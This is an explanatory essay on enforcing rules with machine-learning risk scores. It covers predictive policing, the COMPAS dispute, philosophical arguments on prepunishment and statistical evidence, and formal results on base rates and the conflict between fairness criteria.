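# Using Machine-Learning Predictions to Enforce Rules on Individuals

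## Enforcing a rule by measurement and by prediction

Police forces, courts and benefit offices mostly enforce rules by finding out what a person did. Since the 1930s, some have also acted on statistical estimates of what a person is likely to do. Many of those estimates now come from machine learning, in which a computer derives a procedure from past records instead of following one that people wrote. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and police researchers disagree about whether the estimates are accurate enough to act on, and whether acting on them would be fair even if they were.

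A camera times a driver over 200 metres of a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If she covers them in six seconds, she averaged 120 km/h and broke the limit. Her age and postcode do not affect this finding. The finding can be wrong. The timer may run slow, a clerk may misread the number plate, or her brother may have been driving. But each of these is a mistake about one event, and she can answer it with evidence about that event.

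Now suppose that the traffic authority also has a model that uses her age, address, type of car and pattern of journeys to estimate that she has a 30% chance of getting a speeding ticket in the next year. She may not have driven all week. The estimate is based on what happened to other drivers who resemble her in those four respects, and she has no event to dispute.

### From past records to a score

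Developers build such a model from records of past drivers. Each record contains features, which are the model's inputs, such as age or postcode, and a label, which is the recorded outcome to be predicted, here whether the driver got a ticket in the following year. The label can differ from the driver's conduct, since someone who speeds every night on a road without cameras or patrols is recorded as having no ticket. In training, a program adjusts how much each feature counts until the model's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The model can then turn a new driver's features into a risk score, a number for how likely the driver is to get a ticket. The authority flags everyone who scores above a threshold. It has to choose the threshold itself, because the choice depends on how many wrongly flagged drivers it will accept for each one it flags correctly.

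Training also doesn't require any reason why a feature goes with a label. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an insurer that charges more to cover a bright red sports car because such cars have more accidents, although the owner is a highly skilled driver. The chapter argues that no prediction can fully meet the obvious demand to judge the owner as an individual. Even a device that records how the owner drives is useful to the insurer only through comparison with recordings of other drivers. Better information makes the comparison group more apt, but a prediction always needs one, whereas a speed camera can measure a car's speed without comparing its driver to others.

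Some features are proxies, meaning that they carry information about something else. A postcode can indicate race, which is a protected trait (one on which the law forbids discrimination), so deleting race from the records does not remove it from the model. Proxies are easier to spot in an interpretable model, which a person can follow and check by hand, such as a short table of points. In a black-box model, outsiders cannot trace how the features produce the score, because the model is too complex or the developer keeps it secret.

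In a hypothetical town of 10,000 drivers, 500 will get a speeding ticket next year, so the base rate, the share of the population with the outcome, is 5%. A model flags 400 drivers, of whom 120 get a ticket. Its precision, the share of flagged drivers who get a ticket, is 120 out of 400, or 30%. Its recall, the share of ticketed drivers whom it flagged, is 120 out of 500, or 24%. Overall accuracy hides this poor performance, because the model classifies 93.4% of drivers correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of drivers with a score of 30% get a ticket. Even with perfect calibration, about 70% of those drivers get no ticket.

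### Three uses of a score

The harm from those errors depends on how the authority uses the score. It could fine the driver or take away her licence because of it, which philosophers call prepunishment, meaning punishment for a predicted offence. The score is then the only evidence against her, and each of the 280 wrongly flagged drivers in the town is punished for an offence that never happens. The authority could instead use scores to choose whom to stop or investigate. An officer must then still find an offence, and the harm from a false alarm is the stop itself, which may be slight once but serious if it keeps happening to the same people. Or the authority could forecast which roads will have the most speeding at which hours and send patrols there. This is place-based prediction, whereas person-based prediction forecasts what a named individual will do. No driver has a score under place-based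 prediction, so objections about judging individuals are much weaker, but objections about skewed data still apply because the people who live on those roads bear the extra policing.

Real systems mostly serve the second and third purposes. Most predictive policing concerns places, according to *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the US National Academies' record of a June 2024 workshop. Nancy La Vigne of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, warned there that forecasts of crime hot spots had too often led to excessive policing of the people in them. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a chapter of the same record, Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police listed four ways police use scores of individuals. Some forces give "prolific offenders" extra attention through home visits, surveillance and more arrests. A few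 try to forecast which young people will become such offenders. Others look up a threat score before an officer meets someone, or use predictions to choose people for focused deterrence, a programme that involves other agencies and is not purely enforcement. The US Border Patrol also flags drivers by their travel patterns to help choose whom to stop.

Investigation and punishment can overlap. Mourtgos noted that police who single out prolific offenders may also work with prosecutors to get heavier penalties. Courts come closer to prepunishment than anything in traffic enforcement does. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, report that risk scores help to determine bail and pretrial detention in more than 1,000 US counties and sentences in at least 27 states. A defendant can lose liberty partly because of a high score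 and, in the case of bail, before any conviction.

### The case against

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that such models are unfit for these purposes. It defines "predictive optimization" as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual about whom someone then makes a decision. A speed camera doesn't qualify, because people wrote the speed limit and the camera predicts nothing. Software that learns to grade essays as past teachers graded them doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't predict a future outcome.

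The same definition also excludes place-based policing, the most common form of predictive policing. Wang and colleagues say their critique does not apply to PredPol, a product that forecasts where crime will occur, because it makes no decisions about individuals. They add that being outside the definition does not make a system legitimate. The boundary is a little unstable, since the textbook chapter, which shares two authors with the paper, uses patrol areas as an example of the kind of automation the paper critiques.

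To bring out what can go wrong, the paper invents a US state, West Dakota, that drops its age limit for driving and grants licences by predicted risk. Applicants must pass a driving test and also score well on a model of their chance of an accident in the coming year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more teenagers. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. Accidents do fall at first, and then the gains wear away. West Dakota's troubles illustrate most of the paper's seven objections:

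- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision, because the decision itself changes behaviour: teenagers who passed took themselves for safe drivers and ran more risks.
- The label differs from what the authority cares about, as speeding violations differ from accidents.
- The people in the training data differ from the people whom the model will score, and West Dakota had no records of drivers under 16.
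- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately, with machine learning or without it, in part because people do some things on the spur of the moment.
- Where an outcome is commoner in one group than in another, no adjustment to the algorithm can make every kind of error equal between them, and in West Dakota the burden fell unevenly by race and wealth.
- A proper right of challenge costs so much staff time that it eats up the savings from automation, and without one the rejected teenagers could appeal but had no explanation to argue with.
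- People adapt to whatever the model rewards, as families did when they moved to richer neighbourhoods to improve a child's score.

The researchers also looked for evidence beyond the invented state, which proves nothing by itself. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible cases of predictive optimization, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants before trial, and a tool that screens families for child maltreatment. They report that all seven objections applied to all eight, though often on partial or circumstantial evidence. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they had only such evidence for all seven objections, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of published research. They chose the eight for their consequences and documentation, so the result doesn't show how common the flaws are in other tools. None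 of the eight directs police patrols or stops.

Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues hold that a system that fails at those three things has no legitimate claim to the power it exercises. Since the flaws recur and engineering does not remove them, they conclude that the developer should have to justify each new system before anyone uses it. They ask for more justification when a government decides, when people cannot take their business elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system hands out burdens instead of opportunities. A speeding fine is mild next to detention, but traffic enforcement meets the other three conditions. Good evidence could rebut Wang and colleagues' presumption against a system, but Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, goes further and calls predictive optimization pseudoscience that no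 repair can make harmless.

### The case for

Defenders of predictive policing usually compare it with the guesses officers already make, from experience and past encounters, about who is likely to offend. Mourtgos asked the National Academies workshop whether the public should prefer predictions made "in people's heads" to a system whose algorithm and data outsiders can examine. The approach also assumes, as the sociologist Sarah Brayne explained at the same session, that a small percentage of people commit most violent crime, so police might prevent more of it by concentrating on them. Jillian Snider makes a similar argument about both people and places in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank commentary from July 2026, and asks that police confirm the tools work and add safeguards. A Philadelphia study by Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi gives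 some direct support for preferring algorithms to hunches. It found that an algorithm picked out high-risk individuals significantly better than officers or police analysts did.

Critics such as Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and that officials seldom test the written rules that might replace it. The textbook chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, where authorities ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's purpose. Officials who build a model must at least state what they want it to predict. Economists who write about "prediction policy problems" add that some decisions require only a good forecast.

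The claim about auditing holds for an interpretable model that the police publish, but person-based tools are often black boxes, as John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND told the workshop. A secret score is no easier to examine than a hunch. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are black boxes too, and that a model that takes over an institution's decisions should meet the institution's standard.

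Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a predictive system with. Wang and colleagues compare it with what its developers promise, while its defenders compare it with an officer's intuition, and a mediocre model can fail the first test and pass the second. The defenders' argument is harder to make for speeding, because a camera can establish the offence directly and a score adds nothing to the proof. A future shooting can't be measured yet, so in that case an officer's intuition is the relevant alternative to a model.

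Both positions are older than machine learning. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, serving on a commission that Illinois set up after officials had sold paroles, compared 3,000 parolees on 21 factors, including work record and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. A prisoner earned one point for each factor on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. Illinois adopted the method in 1933 and for decades was the only state to use one of this kind, according to Stevenson and Cox. They trace the method to the eugenic belief in born criminals, though they do not think this origin is enough to condemn today's tools. One of Burgess's assistants, Clark Tibbitts, counted being Black against a prisoner. Modern designers leave race out, but many of the features they keep correlate with it. Such scoring became common in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bureau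 of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) shows that as the tools spread, they dropped family and neighbourhood and came to rely mainly on criminal record. Police forces followed in the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles chief William Bratton promoted crime forecasting and, in 2009, the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop models. Chicago kept a scored list of likely offenders and victims from 2012 to 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*. Police agencies have since largely dropped the phrase "predictive policing" but still use data to anticipate crime, and the US Justice Department's listed uses of AI, which include predictive models, grew by 31% in a year, as reported in FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up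 AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*.

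## Philosophical arguments on punishing a predicted offence

The most obvious objection to fining people because of a score is that some are wrongly flagged, like the 280 drivers in the hypothetical town, but a more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people. Philosophers have also asked whether punishing someone in advance would still be wrong if the prediction were right.

### A ticket for tomorrow

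Christopher New, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, opened the debate in "Time and Punishment" (1992) with an example about speeding. Algy, a motorist in Alaska, intends to break the speed limit at 10.31 the next morning on a remote stretch of road that has radar but no patrols. He radios Ben, a traffic policeman, and both men know that he will do it. Algy will pay the fine before he speeds if Ben issues the ticket now, but will leave the country without paying if Ben waits. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Speeding Indeed*, Ben writes the next day's date on the ticket, delivers it to Algy's address and cashes a cheque from Algy's wife, and Algy speeds the next morning at the time he intended.

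New saw nothing wrong with what Ben did. He concluded that perhaps only a lack of knowledge, rather than a moral rule, prevents people from practising prepunishment.

The obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when he pays. New replied that this objection confuses two principles. The first forbids punishing someone for an offence he never commits, which Ben doesn't do. The second forbids punishing someone before he commits the offence, and New thought this principle far less obvious. Retributivists hold that offenders should suffer because they deserve to, and that punishment restores a balance that the offence upsets. New compared punishment to paying for a television, which a customer can do before or after delivery, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012). *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (Tomlin, 2015) separates two versions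 of the idea that punishment can come first. Either Algy already deserves the fine because he will speed later, or Ben does him a temporary injustice that Algy cancels when he speeds.

New also had an answer for those who justify punishment by deterrence, and *God and Prepunishment* (Strickland, 2011) sets it out. A ticket in advance will not stop Algy from speeding at 10.31, but an ordinary ticket doesn't prevent the offence it punishes either. Both can discourage other drivers, and Algy on other days. New wrote that accepting one and rejecting the other was "mere prejudice".

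Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still change his mind, even at the last minute, and that Ben fails to respect him as a person capable of keeping to the limit. New answered that if Ben knows what Algy will choose, waiting for a change of heart would be "no more than an empty gesture" (quoted in Kaiserman, *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*). According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), New also thought that taking a man at his word shows him at least as much respect as assuming that his resolve will fail.

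Ryan Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, raises two other difficulties. The first is that Algy can hardly find the punishment reasonable while it is still up to him whether he commits the offence. The second is that a driver who pays in advance seems to have bought permission to speed. Kaiserman rejects the second point, arguing that serving a sentence early does not permit the offence any more than serving it late does. To avoid any suggestion of a purchase, Kaiserman defends a harsher version of the case, in which Ben jails Algy for a night against his will.

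New defends punishment in advance only under strict conditions, which matter more for risk scores than who won this exchange. The offence must take place, and the police must believe beyond reasonable doubt that it will. Kaiserman defends the practice only where nobody can justly punish the offender afterwards, and concedes that this is rare. Officials who can punish someone in advance can often prevent the offence instead, and as long as they might prevent it, they don't know that it will happen.

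A driver with a 30% chance of a ticket does not come close to meeting these conditions. She will probably not get a ticket, and if she does speed, a camera can catch her at the time. Ben was convinced because Algy told him what he meant to do, and even a score of 95% would not include such a statement from the driver. So the best-known philosophical defence of prepunishment does not support fining people because they resemble other drivers.

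### Why an advance penalty may not deter

Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, denies that prepunishment would reduce crime, which most of New's critics had granted. Greene imagines a company, MegaTech, that has laid off its payroll staff and lets employees into the vault every Friday to take their own salaries. On Monday its predictors identify the employees who would steal on Friday if nobody intervened, and the company fires those employees. The predictions are reliable enough to count as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

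An employee might be willing to steal only if she ran no risk of punishment. By the time she reached the vault on Friday, Monday's firings would be over, so she would take the money. MegaTech predicts this and fires her on Monday. If the company had instead threatened to fire thieves after the theft, she would have stayed honest and kept her job.

Greene divides people into three groups: the willingly compliant, who would obey the law without the ordinary threat of punishment; the noncompliant, who break the law despite that threat; and the grudgingly compliant, who obey only because of it. Prepunishment, which moves the punishment to before the crime, changes nothing for the first two groups. But it removes the grudgingly compliant group's only reason to obey, and then punishes them for what they would do without that reason. A society that relied on prepunishment alone would jail nearly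 everyone except the willingly compliant.

Suppose the traffic authority took down its cameras and instead fined people every Monday for the speeding they were going to do that week. A driver who had kept to 100 km/h only because of the cameras would face no risk of a fine on Tuesday, so she would speed, and a perfect predictor would have fined her for it on Monday. Studies of real speeding tickets have some bearing on how many drivers are like her.

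Greene accepts that a threat of prepunishment can influence people in other ways. They might change what they want, so that they would not steal even if they could get away with it. Or they might restrict their own future actions, as a driver could by fitting a speed limiter to her car.

Most real systems would punish both before and after the offence. If predictors catch a share *a* of would-be thieves, and investigators later catch a share *b* of those who remain, the overall chance of punishment is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*. But a thief who is deciding whether to steal faces only the risk *b*. Greene works through three combinations:

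| Chance of punishment before the theft | Chance of punishment after it | Overall chance | Risk at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The last two systems punish the same share of would-be thieves, but the two groups of would-be thieves differ. If investigators catch only 10%, the group includes everyone whom a 10% risk fails to deter, many of whom would have obeyed under a stronger threat. If investigators catch 80%, the group includes only people who would steal despite an 80% risk.

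Greene suggests two remedies. One is to keep ordinary enforcement far more reliable than prediction. The other is to use a prediction only after the person has taken a substantial step towards the crime, such as buying a gun, because the threat of punishment gives him a reason not to take that step. Greene accepts that the harm prevented might outweigh the lost deterrence, depending on how many people comply grudgingly and how easily they can bind themselves.

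Kaiserman thinks that prepunishment could still add some deterrence if officials used it only on people they could not punish later. Suppose that the police can punish 30% of murderers afterwards, could punish another 20% only in advance, and can never punish the remaining 50%. For someone who might commit murder one day, adding prepunishment raises the chance of punishment from 30% to 50%. Someone about to commit murder knows that he is not among the 20%, because nobody has punished him, so his chance is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, which is still more than 30%. But Kaiserman admits that the police could produce this last effect by sending each of the 20% a letter instead. On his view, the effect on people at an earlier stage justifies actual punishment, because it gives them a stronger reason to avoid the company and resentments that lead to crime. This answers Greene only in part, because it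 is not a pure system: it keeps ordinary punishment for everyone the police can punish afterwards.

A risk score based on age and postcode would deter even less than MegaTech's predictors. Their predictions change if an employee becomes honest, whereas a driver's score would stay the same even if the driver resolved never to speed again. This problem is separate from Harcourt's argument that profiling can weaken deterrence even when punishment follows the offence.

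### Attempted crimes

Greene (2022) argues in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* that courts already practise prepunishment when they punish some attempted crimes. Nearly everyone in this debate had treated it as imaginary. In one example, friends tell the police that John is plotting to kill his ex-wife, and detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many US states draw, a court can convict John of attempted murder even though he has not harmed anyone. He must have intended to kill and taken a "substantial step", which can be as little as lying in wait.

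On one reading, the court punishes John for forming the intention and taking the step. On the other, it punishes him for the murder he would have committed, and the intention and the step are only evidence that he would have committed it. Greene finds several signs of the second reading in American law. The Code excuses a person who voluntarily and completely gives up the plan, and it recommends, with exceptions, that courts grade an attempt as seriously as the finished crime. Courts in some jurisdictions ask directly whether the defendant would probably have gone ahead if nothing had interrupted him. Defenders of the first reading can also explain these rules, for example by treating a change of heart as an excuse for a wrong already done. Greene claims only that the second reading fits some convictions.

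Part of the dispute is about what the word "prepunishment" covers. Kaiserman would not apply it to John's sentence if the sentence rests on a murder that never takes place, because there is then no crime to punish. Whichever reading is right, attempt law offers no precedent for a fine based on a score, because prosecutors must still prove that John intended to kill and acted on that intention. A score can rest on facts such as being 24 and owning a fast car, which are not steps towards an offence.

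### High probability without proof

The same difficulty arises with offences that have already happened. In the gatecrasher case, a standard example in the philosophy of law, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John, and have no other evidence about him. The chance that he got in without paying is 50.1%, and a claimant in a civil case only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false. Yet few people think John should have to pay, and the same evidence would require all 499 spectators who bought tickets to pay too.

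The unease remains even when the probability is higher. Suppose a sensor on the 100 km/h road counted 1,000 cars last Tuesday, 950 of them speeding, but recorded no number plates. A toll receipt proves that a certain driver was in one of those cars, so the chance that she was speeding is 95%. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less. If only probability mattered, many of those judges should convict her.

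Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, show that courts consider more than the probability that a defendant caused the harm. If a bus causes harm and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company, courts will rely on her testimony. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts usually won't hold it liable, although the risk of a mistake is the same.

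Thomson's explanation is that the ownership figures have no causal connection with the accident. In her example, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and Red Cab operates six of the ten cabs in town. A witness who saw a red cab would supply a causal connection, because the cab's colour would explain why it looked red to him. News of a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also supply one, because the party would help to explain the accident. The connection could also be a common cause. If a red cab with a drunk driver crashed four blocks further on, his drunkenness could explain both accidents.

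Statistics can also have the right connection to an individual case. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the statistics and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant. On Thomson's account, a radar reading counts as evidence about a particular driver because the car's speed produced it, but a postcode does not. Past tickets are harder to classify. A taste for fast driving could explain both the old tickets and a new offence, so the tickets may count as evidence about the driver, but they are weak evidence and do not prove that she sped on any given day.

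It seemed to Thomson "a very hard question to answer" why a causal connection should matter if it need not make the accusation more probable. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her solution is that evidence with such a connection provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct merely by luck.

Enoch and colleagues analyse the problem using a condition on knowledge called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million and hasn't seen the result doesn't know that she has lost, because she would think so even if she had won. Once she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers sometimes make mistakes, because the newspaper would have printed her number if she had won. The sensor's count is like the lottery odds. If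 the driver had kept to the limit on Tuesday, the sensor would have recorded 949 speeders instead of 950, and the authority would still have thought her guilty. A radar gun pointed at her car, however, would have shown a lower speed.

The same philosophers doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, and their paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* still holds that philosophical accounts of knowledge cannot justify the legal rule. They justify the rule by its effect on incentives. If the authority fined everyone on the road because 95% of them speed, a driver would be fined whether or not she slowed down, so she might as well speed. A fine that depends on her own speed gives her a reason to obey. Greene identifies the same defect in prepunishment, since the driver cannot avoid the penalty by obeying at the time.

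The incentive argument has limits. *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) applies it to statistics that supply only a base rate for the defendant's liability, and courts routinely use other statistics, for instance to estimate lost income. A score that includes past tickets also gives a driver some reason to slow down, since a ticket this year would raise her score next year. If the authority refuses to act on the sensor's count, 950 people who did speed go free. But it can avoid this by installing a camera that reads number plates, so the case for fining on statistics alone is much weaker for speeding than for crimes that leave little evidence.

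### One driver, many groups

A ticket issued because "drivers like this one speed" also leaves open which drivers count as like her. Suppose that 12% of drivers under 25 get a speeding ticket in a given year, as do 3% of drivers in her postcode and 1% of drivers who have gone five years without one. She belongs to all three groups. All three rates are correct, but the highest is twelve times the lowest. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to apply to her the reference-class problem.

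Combining the groups may leave only eight drivers who belong to all three. If one of them got a ticket, the rate is 12.5%, based on almost no evidence. With enough further detail, the driver is the only member of her group and there is no rate to apply. In practice, a developer determines the group by choosing the features. Another developer could choose different features and give her a very different score without either of them having made a mistake.

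Enoch and colleagues set the problem aside because it arguably affects direct evidence as well. A witness who is right 70% of the time overall may be right far more often in daylight than at night, so her reliability also depends on which cases are counted. The same is true of a radar gun, but the authority can test the device that took the reading against a car of known speed. It has no similar way to check whether the driver's age or her clean record is the better guide to what she did on Tuesday.

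### Stops and investigations

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended generalisation against the demand that officials judge each person purely as an individual. *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* (Susser, 2021) describes his argument that even judgments that look individual usually depend on statistical inference. People decide what to eat, whom to hire and whether the weather suits a walk based on similar past cases. Schauer considers racial profiling suspect mainly because it relies on bad statistics, since most of the supposed links between race and conduct are false.

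This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all generalisation, but a weaker one to Thomson and to Enoch and colleagues, who accept that every kind of evidence can mislead. We trust a radar gun because of how such devices usually perform, but its reading still changes with the speed of the car. A generalisation about young drivers gives the same result however slowly a particular young driver is going.

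Accuracy also does not settle whether a generalisation is fair. Susser cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that past discrimination is probably an important cause of any real difference in crime rates between races, so it is unfair to burden minorities further because of that difference. Adam Hosein objects that racial profiling conveys to the people it targets that they have a lower political status. Both objections apply to stops as much as to fines. The reference-class problem does too, because police who rank drivers by score also have to choose comparison groups.

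Most of the other arguments apply only to penalties, not to stops. An officer who stops a car needs suspicion, not a finding of guilt, and suspicion is a matter of probability, whatever level the law requires. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics alone can make an action rational, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. Drivers also still have an incentive to obey the speed limit, because those who do are not fined. Smilansky's objection has little force either, since a driver who is stopped is still free to obey.

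But the burden of repeated stops remains. Susser points out that the police used to single people out mostly for something suspicious they were doing at the time. Chicago's list included some people because they had been victims of crime, and they could do nothing to avoid attention. Susser argues that this violates a moral presumption of innocence that extends beyond the courtroom. In his view, the police either are sure what a person will do, and so treat her as a machine, or accept that they may be wrong and sacrifice her interests to everyone else's.

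The second half of that dilemma would rule out too much, including breath-test checkpoints, where police stop many innocent drivers for the sake of other people. But a checkpoint spreads the burden over everyone who uses the road, whereas scores concentrate it on the same few people regardless of how they behave. Susser would rather give the predictions to social workers, who would treat a high score as a sign that someone needs help. A false alarm would then lead to some unnecessary help at public expense rather than another police encounter for an innocent person.

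Taking away a driver's licence because of her score is harder to classify. The authority could say that it was preventing accidents, not punishing anyone, and both Kaiserman and Lake treat prevention as separate from punishment. Courts that detain defendants before trial can say the same. Calling the measure prevention would avoid New's and Smilansky's arguments, which concern punishment. It would not answer the arguments about incentives, because a driver who will lose her licence however carefully she drives has one less reason to drive carefully.

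## Formal results on errors, fairness and deterrence

### Base rates and false alarms

Most of the drivers whom a fairly good model flags can be innocent, simply because the offence is rare. Precision depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags anyway:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

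The numerator is the share of the population that the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 drivers, 2% will speed dangerously next month. A model flags 80% of these drivers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 dangerous drivers, but also 9,800 of the other 98,000. Only 14% of the 11,400 drivers it flags will speed dangerously.

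The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a driver is dangerous by *r*/*f*, which is 8 here, so odds of 2 to 98 become 16 to 98. Despite this large increase, a flagged driver is still probably not dangerous. For 95% of its flags to be right at the same recall, the model could wrongly flag only 84 of the 98,000 drivers who are not dangerous, fewer than one in a thousand.

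A developer can also raise precision without improving the model, by predicting a broader outcome. Suppose the outcome is now "will exceed the limit at some point next month", and 60% of drivers will. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model flags 48,000 drivers correctly and 4,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 92%. But a driver who makes 50 trips in the month may speed on only one of them, and the score doesn't show which one. An officer who stops her on a given day because of her score may well find her within the limit.

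Real base rates for speeding vary just as much with how the violation is defined. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) studies speed cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague. There, 13.5% of recorded rides were above the limit, but only 0.3% led to a ticket, because the authority ignored anything less than 14 km/h over. A model with the invented recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 56% at predicting which rides break the limit and about 2% at predicting which rides end in a ticket.

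### The dispute over COMPAS

False alarms may also fall more heavily on one group than on another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and checked which defendants faced a new criminal charge within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a flag. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

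| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new charge within two years) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| False-positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False-negative rate (reoffenders not flagged) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

ProPublica called the risk-scoring tool COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which sold the tool, answered that its predictions were correct about equally often for both races, as it had designed them to be, and that a test with this property could not be biased. ProPublica then asked readers to consider the scores from the position of a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

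Differences in criminal record explain only part of the racial gap in risk scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

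According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica's reporters assembled the two-year records inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The true precision was therefore lower than the table suggests. Correcting the error hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

### Why the two tests conflict

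Both sides read the same table correctly. Researchers then proved that, in general, no better tool could have satisfied both.

An invented example shows why. Twice as many drivers in District A as in District B will get a speeding ticket next year, and the model has the same precision and recall in both districts.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drivers who will get a ticket | 400 | 200 |
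| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

Among drivers who will get no ticket, those in District A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other district. Lowering A's false-positive rate to 12.5% would limit the model to 75 wrong flags there. With precision still at 60%, it could make only about 112 correct flags, so recall in A would fall from 75% to 28%. The two districts would then differ in recall instead of in false-positive rate.

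No choice of numbers avoids the conflict. If the two districts have the same recall and the same false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a ticket by the same amount, *r*/*f*, in each. The odds before a flag are 400 to 600 in A and 200 to 800 in B, so the odds after a flag must also differ, and so must the precision. The only exceptions are models whose flags are all correct or all wrong. Chouldechova published this result as an equation for the false-positive rate, which is the precision formula rearranged.

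Her result concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. They ask for calibration within each group, and they also ask that people with the same outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to. Call the average *y* for drivers who will get a ticket and *x* for drivers who won't. Calibration makes the average score in each district equal to its base rate, which gives one equation for each:

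- District A: 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4
- District B: 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2

Doubling the second equation gives 1.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4. Subtracting the first leaves *x* = 0, so *y* = 1. The score must therefore be 0 for every driver who will stay clear and 1 for every driver who won't, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many imperfect scores would satisfy them. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of judges who estimate risk by intuition.

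A calibrated score can sometimes yield equal error rates once an official turns it into yes-or-no decisions, but the precision of those decisions will then differ between the groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell 2023) reports that if practitioners tolerate a small margin, many models come close to equalising both precision and error rates, even when base rates differ moderately. How small the margin can be depends on the data. A bound in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) implies that if base rates differ by 20 percentage points and a calibrated score differs from the true outcome (0 or 1) by 0.4 on average, the gaps between the groups' average scores must average at least 8 points.

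Chouldechova equalized COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants in the Broward data by requiring a higher score before flagging a Black defendant. This left a moderate gap in precision, which stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose to 69% for Black defendants. Equalizing both precision and false-positive rates would have had a much larger drawback, because the tool would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

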